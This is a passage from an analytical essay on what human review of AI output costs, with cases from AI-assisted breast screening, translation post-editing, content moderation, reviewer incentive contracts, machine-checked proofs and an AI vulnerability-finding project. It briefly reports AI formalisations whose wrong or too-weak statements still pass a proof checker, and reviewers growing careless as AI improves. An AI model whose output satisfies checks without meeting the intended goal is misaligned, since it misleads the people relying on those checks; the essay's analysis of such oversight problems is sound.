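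### What a reading costs

At Linköping University Hospital in Sweden, the saving was close to zero. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) reports that a radiologist there costs €79 an hour and reads 29 examinations in that time, or €2.70 a reading. The AI licence costs €1.90 per examination. The hospital is more cautious than MASAI was and gives two readings to examinations scoring 8 to 10, about 30 per cent of the total.

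The table is a calculation from these prices, not a published result. It leaves out consensus meetings and follow-up tests. The last column is the review share defined earlier, which also counts the mammogram (€30.50) and the invitation (€0.70).

| | Human readings per woman | Reading cost | AI licence | Reading as a share of reading and AI | Review share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, no AI | 2.00 | €5.40 | – | 100% | 15% |
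| AI triage, Linköping's rule | 1.30 | €3.51 | €1.90 | 65% | 10% |
| AI triage, MASAI's rule | 1.07 | €2.89 | €1.90 | 60% | 8% |
| One reading of every image, with AI | 1.00 | €2.70 | €1.90 | 59% | 8% |

Linköping's rule costs one cent more per woman than double reading, while MASAI's rule saves about 60 cents on an examination that costs over €36. In the insurance example, human review's share of the cost of a decision rises towards 100 per cent as AI gets cheaper. In breast screening, that share would stay at about 8 per cent with one reader even if the AI licence were free, because taking the image costs far more than reading it.

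Rising pay would change this slowly. Lyth and colleagues use prices from 2023 only, so their figures can't show how radiologists' pay has moved. If pay rose by 3 per cent a year for ten years and the licence price stayed the same, a reading would cost €3.63, and Linköping's rule would save about 64 cents per woman. That change is consistent with Baumol's argument, but it is probably too small to make a hospital reorganise its screening.

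*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) puts the staff cost of one reading in Britain at £25.11, based on average salaries (£113,962 for a radiologist) and adjusted for the mix of staff, their workload and arbitration. AI costs £5.91 per examination, made up of a £2.02 licence and £3.89 for computing infrastructure, governance and staff oversight. Replacing one of the two human readers with AI would save about £19 per examination, and the remaining human reading would make up 81 per cent of the combined cost of that reading and the AI.

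The £25.11 seems too high for the reading alone. At that salary and 1,600 working hours a year, it would buy about 21 minutes of a radiologist's time. Readings in Norway's screening database take 41 seconds on average, and Hovda and colleagues allow one minute to be safe. At one minute and Swedish pay, a reading costs €1.32, which is less than the Swedish licence. Whether AI saves money on reading therefore depends mostly on how much of a radiologist's working day one counts as part of each reading.

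People also have to calibrate and check the AI. Google's system was more sensitive than the first human reader on old NHS images, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. But when 12 sites ran it on new cases without letting it affect care, its scores shifted and its thresholds needed recalibrating. Hovda and colleagues warn that local testing and continuing quality checks often fall to radiologists, physicists and IT staff, who are already scarce.

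### What the published analyses recommend

Lyth and colleagues modelled 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. Linköping's rule saved €20,703 by avoiding 11,810 human readings, but the AI licences cost €20,840. Total costs still fell by €59,320, because in the model AI finds cancers earlier, when they are cheaper to treat. The women also gained 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year in full health.

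Those gains are probably overstated. The model assumes that every extra cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared between screenings, which roughly halves the number of interval cancers. The final MASAI results, published six months later, showed a 12 per cent fall, and even that was uncertain. Without the health gains, the case for AI in Linköping is that it saves radiologists' time at no extra cost. Lyth and colleagues similarly suggest that the shortage of radiologists might justify the slightly higher cost of screening even if AI found no more cancers.

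The paper's other scenarios help show which readings are worth keeping. Giving every woman just one human reading, whatever her score, would save about €9,000 more in screening costs than Linköping's rule but lose 2 QALYs, or €4,500 saved per QALY lost. Also leaving mammograms that score 7 or below to AI alone would save another €20,900 but lose another 3.6 QALYs, or about €5,800 per QALY. Neither saving justifies the lost health if a QALY is worth €50,000, as the paper assumes, even if the true health losses were a fifth as large.

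Hill and Roadevin reach the opposite conclusion about the last human reader, ranking AI alone as the most cost-effective option. In their model of the NHS programme, which draws on ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of the two readers with AI saves £31 per woman over her lifetime, and replacing both saves £160. Keeping both radiologists and adding AI gives the best health results, but it costs about £2.6 million for each additional QALY compared with one radiologist plus AI, far above the £20,000 limit used in the NHS analysis.

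There therefore seems to be a strong case for dropping the second reader of every image, but not for dropping the only remaining one. In Hill and Roadevin's model, 1,535 of every 100,000 women die of breast cancer with AI alone, and 1,506 with one radiologist plus AI. Dropping the radiologist saves about £440,000 for each of the 29 additional deaths. If readings cost a tenth of what the model assumes and the saving shrank in proportion, it would be £44,000 per death. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* also favours keeping a radiologist, because it found that full automation costs more once follow-up is included.

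### What drove the cut

Pay and budgets explain little of the change, at least in Sweden. Linköping adopted its system in 2021 even though the licence, at full price, would have cancelled out the saving on readings. The hospital's temporary discounts may have helped. Better detection is a good reason to buy the software and probably made the change acceptable to doctors, but the Spanish and German results show that it doesn't justify removing a reader.

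The shortage of radiologists fits the evidence better. ScienceBlog attributes adoption in Sweden and Denmark largely to a lack of staff, and the Danish delays are consistent with that. Hill and Roadevin report that Britain's health service has 29 per cent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, and that about a quarter of breast radiologists are likely to retire within five years. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's health service is exploring AI for similar reasons, and mentions rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, the staff who take the images.

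In Baumol's model a shortage cannot last, because employers raise pay until they have the workers they want. A public health service with fixed pay scales and long training times may have empty posts and waiting lists instead. In that case, the €2.70 understates the cost of a reading, since the radiologist could be examining a patient with a lump. A programme can also reach Naito's capacity limit with a steady number of images if reviewers retire or other departments need them.

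Pressure to cut review can therefore arise without growth in the number of decisions under review. Growth elsewhere may still matter, because Hovda and colleagues describe rising demand for radiology in general, and screening competes with that demand for the same staff. The cost gap also matters less than it first appears, because a substitute good enough to replace one of the two readers made the cut possible, even though its price was close to that of the reading it replaced.

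Replacing one reader with AI would free little of radiologists' time. Reading mammograms takes only 9 per cent of the working time of radiologists at Norway's breast centres, so replacing one reader everywhere would free 4.5 per cent, or 3.3 full-time posts nationwide. Each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, so this saving would disappear if AI led radiologists to recall 4.9 per cent of women instead of 3.2 per cent. In MASAI the recall rate rose by 8 per cent in relative terms, which would take up about half a post in Norway. In England, a trial called EDITH will test AI reading on nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for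 more radiologists.

### Where the remaining readings go

Triage makes reading cheaper and keeps the second radiologist for the images most likely to show cancer. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers found at screening but only 45 per cent of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. More than half of the missed cancers would therefore still get only one reading. Some may not have been visible at the time, but finding the rest would depend on one radiologist noticing something in an image that the software scored as less suspicious. Radiologists in MASAI saw the scores, partly so that they would expect fewer cancers in such images and recall fewer healthy women. That expectation could also make them less careful, a problem discussed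 in the next section.

Radiologists also keep many of the AI's alarms from leading to recalls. In MASAI the system flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39 per cent. At Linköping's prices, reading the 655 examinations twice costs about €3,500, while recalling the other 400 women would have cost about €148,000. On cost alone, these readings are among the most valuable in the programme, though some of the 400 women may have had cancer.

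How radiologists use the time they save is less clear. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, suggests that it could go to other clinical tasks and might shorten patients' waits, but the trial did not test this. One possible use is extra imaging for women whom AI rates as high risk despite a normal mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, in the ScreenTrustMRI trial, such women had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure" if they received an MRI scan. Hill and Roadevin price a breast MRI at £392, about 66 times what AI costs per mammogram. A programme that used the saved time this way would have its radiologists reading fewer images, each more likely to show cancer, and could easily spend more than before.

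## Reviewers' pay and the case of translators

Radiologists are scarce and hospitals have plenty of other work for them, so a screening programme has to compete for their time. Baumol expected such competition to keep pay in stagnant work in line with pay in the wider economy, and he thought it very unlikely that a labour market would be sealed off from the others. But AI may take over the other jobs that reviewers could move to, or the reviewing itself.

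### What theory predicts

Baumol's account applies to reviewers only if their work still requires a person and they can earn more elsewhere as productivity rises there.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops the first assumption. In this model AI can do all economically valuable work, which would include review, if it has enough computing power. Pay then converges to:

Wage = A × CEU

*A* is the value of a unit of computing power. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the amount of computing needed to reproduce the most demanding work the person can do. If $20 of computing could reproduce an hour of a claims reviewer's work, an employer would have no reason to pay more than $20 for that hour.

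This need not make workers poorer. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages end up at least as high as before AI. But they stop growing with the economy, and Baumol's first proposition depends on that growth. Restrepo expects people may keep some work that growth does not depend on, possibly including customer support and judicial work. Pay for this work would still be capped at the cost of the computing needed to do it, because above that level automation would be cheaper.

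If the reviewer's pay in the insurance example fell at the same rate as the price of computing, a review share of 50 per cent would stay at 50 per cent.

Pay may not move steadily toward that point. It adjusts gradually if computing power is the limit on automation, but if the limit is that nobody has yet worked out how to automate a task, people who do it can earn a large premium for a while and then lose it suddenly. Reviewers' pay could therefore rise for some years even if Restrepo is right about where it ends up.

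Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, assumes that AI will never do some work, however cheap computing becomes. Wong distinguishes skill that people acquire through lived experience, such as noticing that a pupil has stopped listening, from skill that AI can learn from written records. Some tasks need both, and neither can replace the other. As AI makes everything else cheaper, spending shifts towards these tasks. Few people can supply the experience these tasks require, so its price rises, as in Baumol's model. Pay for ordinary cognitive skill falls as AI takes over routine work, but later recovers because the tasks left to people also need that skill.

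The effect on reviewers then depends on what they review. Comparing a plumber's report with an insurance policy takes mostly ordinary cognitive skill, while hearing a claimant's appeal in person takes more skill with people. Wong scored 746 American occupations on how much they involve caring for, coordinating and influencing other people. Among those highly exposed to AI, nurses and primary school teachers scored high, and paralegals and office clerks scored low. Most of the review covered so far looks closer to paralegal work than to nursing.

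In their models, Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, while Wong assumes that for some tasks no amount will. Neither tests the assumption on reviewers, but translators have been correcting machine output for years.

### What post-editing costs

In post-editing, software translates a text and a translator corrects the result. This work is human review of AI output, and it has a market price.

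Machine translation costs very little. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists $20 per million characters for the standard model, or about 12 cents per 1,000 words at six characters per word, including the space. A model trained on the customer's own texts costs up to four times as much.

For the human part, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland for *Lost in compensation*. In mid-2024, translation agencies paid Belgian freelancers a mean of €0.06 per word for post-editing and a median of €0.05. The table treats a dollar and a euro as equal, which hardly affects the result.

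| Per 1,000 words | AI-side cost | Post-editor | Review share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, mean rate | 0.12 | 60 | 99.8% |
| Standard model, median rate | 0.12 | 50 | 99.8% |
| Custom model, median rate | 0.48 | 50 | 99.0% |
| Standard model, median rate, plus 20 for software and management | 20.12 | 50 | 71% |

The 20 in the last row is an assumption, but an agency does have to find clients, assign the work and pay for software. On the narrower count, translation has already reached the point the insurance example reaches after five years. The post-editor costs over 400 times as much as the machine, so making the machine free would save the buyer only 12 cents out of 50 euros.

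As in the insurance example, reviewers' pay hardly affects the review share. In the second row, the share would still be 99.5 per cent at half the median rate. A review share close to 100 per cent is therefore no evidence that reviewers' pay has kept up with other workers' pay.

### How translators' pay has moved

The same agencies paid a mean of €0.10 and a median of €0.09 a word for translation from scratch, so post-editing paid 40 to 44 per cent less. A translator who switches to post-editing has to work 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast to earn as much per hour. Agencies took a further discount on about 80 per cent of the post-editing jobs they priced by the word, usually for passages that resemble earlier translations.

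The pay cut can be larger. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* quotes a subtitle translator who said that one large agency had paid $5 per minute of video for translation and offered $1.50 for post-editing. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly income. But a Berlin translator in The Guardian's *'Being Human Helps'* (2026) found that post-editing took as long as translating, and her job offers had dropped from four a month to one.

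The hourly figures are less alarming than the per-word prices, since a lower price per word does not necessarily mean lower pay per hour. Among Belgian agencies that paid by the hour, the mean rate was €33 for post-editing, €35 for translation and €38 for revising another person's translation. But only seven translators reported an hourly rate for post-editing and five for translation, so these averages could easily be off by several euros.

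Showing a trend also requires data from more than one year, such as the annual European Language Industry Survey. Girletti and Lefer report that in 2024 this survey recorded an overall fall in freelancers' prices and workload for the first time. Because prices elsewhere were rising, translators' rates fell further in real terms. In the 2025 edition, 57 per cent of freelancers said they earned enough from the work and 23 per cent were considering leaving it. In another European survey from 2024, however, about 70 per cent of some 600 respondents reported stable or rising rates. People who answer surveys about pay may not be typical, and the two surveys probably reached different translators.

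Transaction records avoid that problem. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on freelancers before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, translators completed fewer jobs and earned less, but their prices did not change significantly. Web developers completed more jobs and earned more. The translators lost income because they had less work, which a survey of rates would not show.

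Employment data support the same conclusion. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became available as an app in 2010, and found lower translator employment where people used it more. According to the Financial Times, translators' share of American employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030, as Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) note in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*.

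The change in the volume of translation is harder to determine. HitHorizons' *Europe's Language Services in Decline* reports that the revenue of European translation and interpreting companies fell 11 per cent, from €6.30 billion in 2022 to €5.62 billion in 2024, while their staff shrank by 5 per cent. These figures exclude sole proprietors, and therefore many freelancers. BeTranslated's *Most Profitable Languages for Translators in 2026*, a translation company's blog post, cites an industry estimate of $71.7 billion worldwide for 2024 and a projection of $75.7 billion for 2025.

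Revenue can fall while the number of words translated grows. If the price of half of all words fell from €0.10 to €0.06, the average price would drop by 20 per cent. An 11 per cent fall in revenue would then mean 11 per cent more words, which would still not have been enough to keep every translator busy.

### Why pay can fall when review is all that is left

Suppose 100 translators each translate 2,000 words a day, and post-editing lets each handle 4,000. If clients still want 200,000 words a day, 50 people can do the work. If a lower price raises demand to 300,000 words, the work needs 75 people. Demand has to double to 400,000 words before all 100 have a full day's work.

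The translators whom AI displaces are also the people best qualified to review its output. Some will take a lower rate rather than have no work, and agencies can then offer that rate to everyone. This differs from Baumol's schools and orchestras, where rising productivity in factories did not put teachers or musicians out of work. Reviewers' pay could fall in the same way at an insurer that automated claims handling and then asked its former claims handlers to apply for a smaller number of reviewing jobs.

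Translators' pay can fall only so far, because they leave once another job pays better. After enough of them have left, Baumol's mechanism should work again from a lower starting point, and post-editing rates should rise in line with pay in the other jobs translators could take. If AI is also depressing pay in those jobs, translators' pay can fall further, and the outcome looks more like Restrepo's.

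Translators can take many years to leave the profession. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025, and almost half the respondents had worked as translators for more than 20 years. When asked whether AI made them think of leaving, 29 per cent said yes, 53 per cent said no and the rest were undecided. People who have spent that long practising a skill may accept poor rates for a long time.

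The adjustment could also overshoot. Of the 48 respondents in a position to supervise a student placement, nearly half had become less willing to do so or were no longer willing at all. In the European survey, the share of translators in their first two years who saw the work as a viable long-term career fell from 69 to 41 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Experienced post-editors might then be scarce and expensive in ten or fifteen years, which is the loss of reviewing skill that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

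The low rates for post-editing are partly a result of bargaining power, not simply of how much skill the work takes. Swiss freelancers who post-edit directly for clients charge a mean of 94 francs an hour, slightly more than the 90 they charge for revision. Belgian post-editors work mostly through agencies that set the rate, and in Girletti and Lefer's *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025) only 21 per cent of them were satisfied with what they earned from post-editing.

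Although post-editors are cheaper than translators, clients still have a financial reason to do without them. A client who pays €50 for 1,000 post-edited words instead of €100 for a translation from scratch saves half the money, but could save nearly all of the rest by publishing the machine's output, which costs 12 cents. The pressure to skip review comes from the gap between 12 cents and €50, and it would be almost as large if post-editors earned €40.

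### Content moderators

Pay for content moderators, who check posts that software has flagged or users have reported, depends partly on where companies choose to hire them. The Verge reported in 2019 that a contractor in Phoenix paid Facebook moderators $28,800 a year. In 2022 Time magazine reported that some moderators in Nairobi, working for the contractor Sama, took home about $1.50 an hour. Facebook can move the work to Nairobi, although a moderator there cannot easily take a job in Phoenix. The option of moving the work therefore holds down moderators' pay in places where wages are higher.

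Low pay did not protect content moderators' jobs. Sama gave up content moderation in 2023, and Facebook's owner, Meta, moved the work to another contractor. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TikTok was cutting hundreds of jobs in Malaysia, most of them in moderation, as it relied more on AI.

### Paying people to stay careful

Most Belgian agencies pay post-editors by the word, so a post-editor who skims earns more per hour than one who reads closely. Clients would soon have noticed the skimming when machine translation was poor, but as the technology improves, a careless post-editor is less likely to be caught. The cost of careful review can therefore rise even if reviewers' pay and the number of decisions stay the same.

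The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises steeply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may then rationally abandon review, delay adopting the better system or even prefer a worse one that keeps its staff alert.

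Suppose that the insurer cannot observe how carefully a reviewer reads a file. It can only find out later whether the decision was right, and it pays a fee only if it was. Reading carefully takes the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches every error, while approving the AI's proposal unread takes no effort and catches none.

If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the careless reviewer still collects the fee on 90 per cent of files. Being careful raises that to 100 per cent, so the effort earns the reviewer one tenth of a fee. The fee must be at least $10 for this to be worth $1. If the AI is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, being careful earns one hundredth of a fee, and the fee must be $100. With *e* and *d* for the error and catch rates, as before, and *c* for the cost of the effort, the smallest fee that works is:

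Fee = c / (e × d)

The table compares this fee with the loss that a careful review prevents, if each uncaught error costs $300.

| AI error rate | Smallest fee per file | Loss prevented per file |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $30.00 |
| 5% | $20 | $15.00 |
| 1% | $100 | $3.00 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $0.30 |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, a careful reading takes $1 of effort and prevents a loss of $3, so it is worth doing. But the insurer would have to pay $100 to get it, and will sensibly refuse. In this example, careful reading is worth the effort but not what the insurer would have to pay at every error rate between about 0.3 and 5.8 per cent. Below 0.3 per cent, it is not worth the effort.

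Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results and the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*e*. More elaborate rules, such as bonuses for reaching a target, random spot checks and comparisons between workers, may slow this growth, but the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

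The proofs assume that pay can never be negative. If the insurer could fine a reviewer $100 for each error that got through, a careful reviewer would never pay the fine and the insurer would not need the enormous fee. Employers can rarely impose such fines, although the risk of losing a job or a professional licence may have a similar effect.

The rules in the proofs also reward correct results whether they come from the reviewer or the AI. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the insurer pays 99 of every 100 fees for decisions that the AI got right by itself. The insurer could instead pay $100 only when a reviewer catches a real error, which would average $1 a file. But it would have to confirm every correction, and a careful reviewer might review several hundred files without earning anything.

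Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to make the reward more regular. If the insurer alters the AI's proposal in 5 per cent of files and pays $20 for each planted error that the reviewer corrects, careful reading earns an average of $1 a file, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them and skim the rest. Reusing the AI's past mistakes helps, but a very accurate system makes few.

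It is uncertain how far the problem extends beyond pay tied to accuracy. Many reviewers earn a salary and take some pride in their work. But Bastani and Cachon argue, according to the Wharton summary, that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Harvard D3 describes a related hypothesis from the researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that people who work with very good AI risk "falling asleep at the wheel". In a 2023 experiment that Wong recounts, consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to solve a problem chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities. This fits the hypothesis, but the consultants may have trusted the AI because its answers were convincing rather than because checking took too much effort.

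The same incentive could raise some people's pay. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models investment projects in which AI and a person do different parts of the job. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the person shirks, so the employer has to pay more to make effort worthwhile. Post-editors have had no such raise, perhaps because agencies can replace them easily and a mistranslated sentence usually costs much less than a failed investment.

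Planted errors may suit breast screening better than translation. To keep radiologists alert when the AI gives an image a low score, a programme could mix in old mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer. Adding one for every 50 readings would increase the number of readings by 2 per cent, at about five cents per woman at Linköping's prices. But radiologists would also see a cancer roughly four times as often, and if that led them to recall more healthy women, the follow-up tests would cost far more than the extra readings.

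## Mathematical proofs and security flaws

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, which gives mathematicians an alternative to paying reviewers to stay careful. In 2026 AI systems produced large numbers of such proofs. They also reported tens of thousands of possible security flaws, but a person still has to confirm most of them.

### What the computer checks

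Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof. A program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The checker applies fixed rules to every line, whereas an AI code reviewer can overlook a fault much as a person can.

The proof checker cannot check whether the statement is the one its author intended, so a person has to read it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, but in Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved.

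A mistranslated statement is more dangerous when it is too easy to prove, because its proof will pass. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate a deliberately wrong calculation into Lean, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong calculation became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5 per cent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 per cent of the time, so nearly a third of the translations that compiled meant something else. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a reason to stress the need for experts, but anyone can check the example.

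### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release contained a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, and a referee who spent ten seconds on each would need about 47,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years.

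The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the statement is correct, the code compiles and proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs compared its theorem with the statement in Mathlib, and several independently written checkers went through the proof. The extra checkers were worth running because, as Xena notes, Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness.

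Only the statement required mathematical judgement, and people had already done most of that work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported on the formal statement more than a year before the proof existed, and experts had vetted the statement. Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis and supplies its own statements for it. All the statements together take up about twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*.

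Understanding the proof will take much longer than checking it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of AI. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright. As with code review, catching errors is only one reason for people to read a proof. A mathematician who wants to know why the hypothesis is true gains little from learning that the proof passed a computer check.

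### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code did not contain a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Referees therefore have to check the main result of roughly 450 papers by reading the proof. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

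Suppose a referee needs 20 hours to check a paper's proof, but only one hour to compare a Lean statement with the theorem in the paper. (Twenty hours may be too low, since a mathematician posting on social media quotes an assessment that even experts found most of the papers hard to read (theHigherGeometer, 2026).) Checking all 722 papers by hand would take 14,440 hours. With usable Lean statements for about 270 of them, it would take about 9,300 hours, and with statements for all of them, 722 hours.

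Machine checking cuts the human time per paper by 95 per cent in this example. But, as Naito argued, if submissions keep compounding, a one-off saving only delays the problem. To keep up, people would also have to get faster at comparing statements. They can if a library they trust already contains the definitions, as Mathlib did for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts check a definition once, and people who use it afterwards don't have to check it again.

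Newer subjects can need far more reading. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement was right. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

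A Lean proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof shows that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also include an argument that there are infinitely many, which readers still depend on referees to check.

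### Proofs about software

Programs can also be proved correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The main obstacle used to be cost. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core that took 20 person-years to verify, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of code per person per year.

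Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Claude proved that no input up to a certain size could cause one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of this guarantee, which is much narrower than the one for seL4.

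| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 8,700 lines of C | 239 fuzz-test programs that call the libraries |
| Property | The code does exactly what its specification requires | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Inputs | All | All under 64 MB |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |

The library proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips and rely on a model of the chip and of Linux. They do not cover parts of a library that the tests never reach, or the x86 chips in most servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof covering one x86 program from start to finish. A library could also pass while returning wrong answers, for example by turning every picture upside down, as long as it didn't crash.

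The comparison with 20 person-years therefore overstates the saving, because the two projects proved different things. Much of the work on seL4 went into deciding what the code should do. Almost every program shares the requirement "it does not crash", so nobody had to write or read a new specification for each library. The length of the proofs does not measure the saving either, because a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared within five days of the proof's release.

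Claude has also proved a property closer to full correctness. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), it showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to the format's published standard, which engineers had written decades earlier. Most business software has no such specification, and AI cannot yet write one reliably. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which AI-written specifications scored near 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on whether they matched the code.

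### A backlog of security flaws

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses Claude to look for security flaws in other people's software. Outside security firms review some of the candidate flaws, and Anthropic then reports flaws to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects. The table compares the November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard with earlier figures recorded in VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*, Openwall (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

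| | 22 May | Late August to early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Share reviewed | 8% | 19% | 17% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | – | 629 |

Human review in this case means confirming that a flaw exists. The project is short of both review and repairs, but these are separate shortages because repairing a flaw is new programming work.

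Over the summer, the firms reviewed about 3,100 candidates, almost exactly as many as Claude added, so the existing backlog of 21,000 did not shrink. On 8 October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" and offered to send maintainers unreviewed reports on request. The number of candidates then rose by nearly 9,000 in 25 days. By November, 63 per cent of all reports sent to maintainers had not passed through an outside firm.

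This fits the idea that review comes under pressure because of the work it prevents. The surge came after Anthropic relaxed the requirement for review, although the company may also have scanned more projects or used better models. At the autumn's pace of about 20 reviews a day, the firms would need more than four years to clear the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, even if Claude found no more.

The dashboard counts only flaws, so it cannot show how much of the cost comes from review. If confirming each candidate flaw took four hours at $100 an hour, clearing the backlog would cost about $12.6 million. A large AI company could probably afford that, but it would also have to find nearly 80 person-years of skilled labour, so the shortage may be more of qualified people than of money, as in breast screening.

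Sending unreviewed reports shifts the work of confirming them to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is among those who have complained. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), he said in May that hours of checking had reduced five "confirmed" findings to one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that VulnCheck tracked, the curl project rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

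Those results look much worse than those of the outside firms, which have confirmed 94 per cent of reviewed candidates. Curl is only one project, and specialists have examined its code for years, so real flaws may be unusually rare there. But the firms' figure is also generous. KIberblick notes that it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not want to fix as valid. Between August and November, confirmed findings rose by 1,433 while reviewed candidates rose by only 1,368, so at least 65 earlier rejections must have become confirmations.

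### Why so few of the flaws have been repaired

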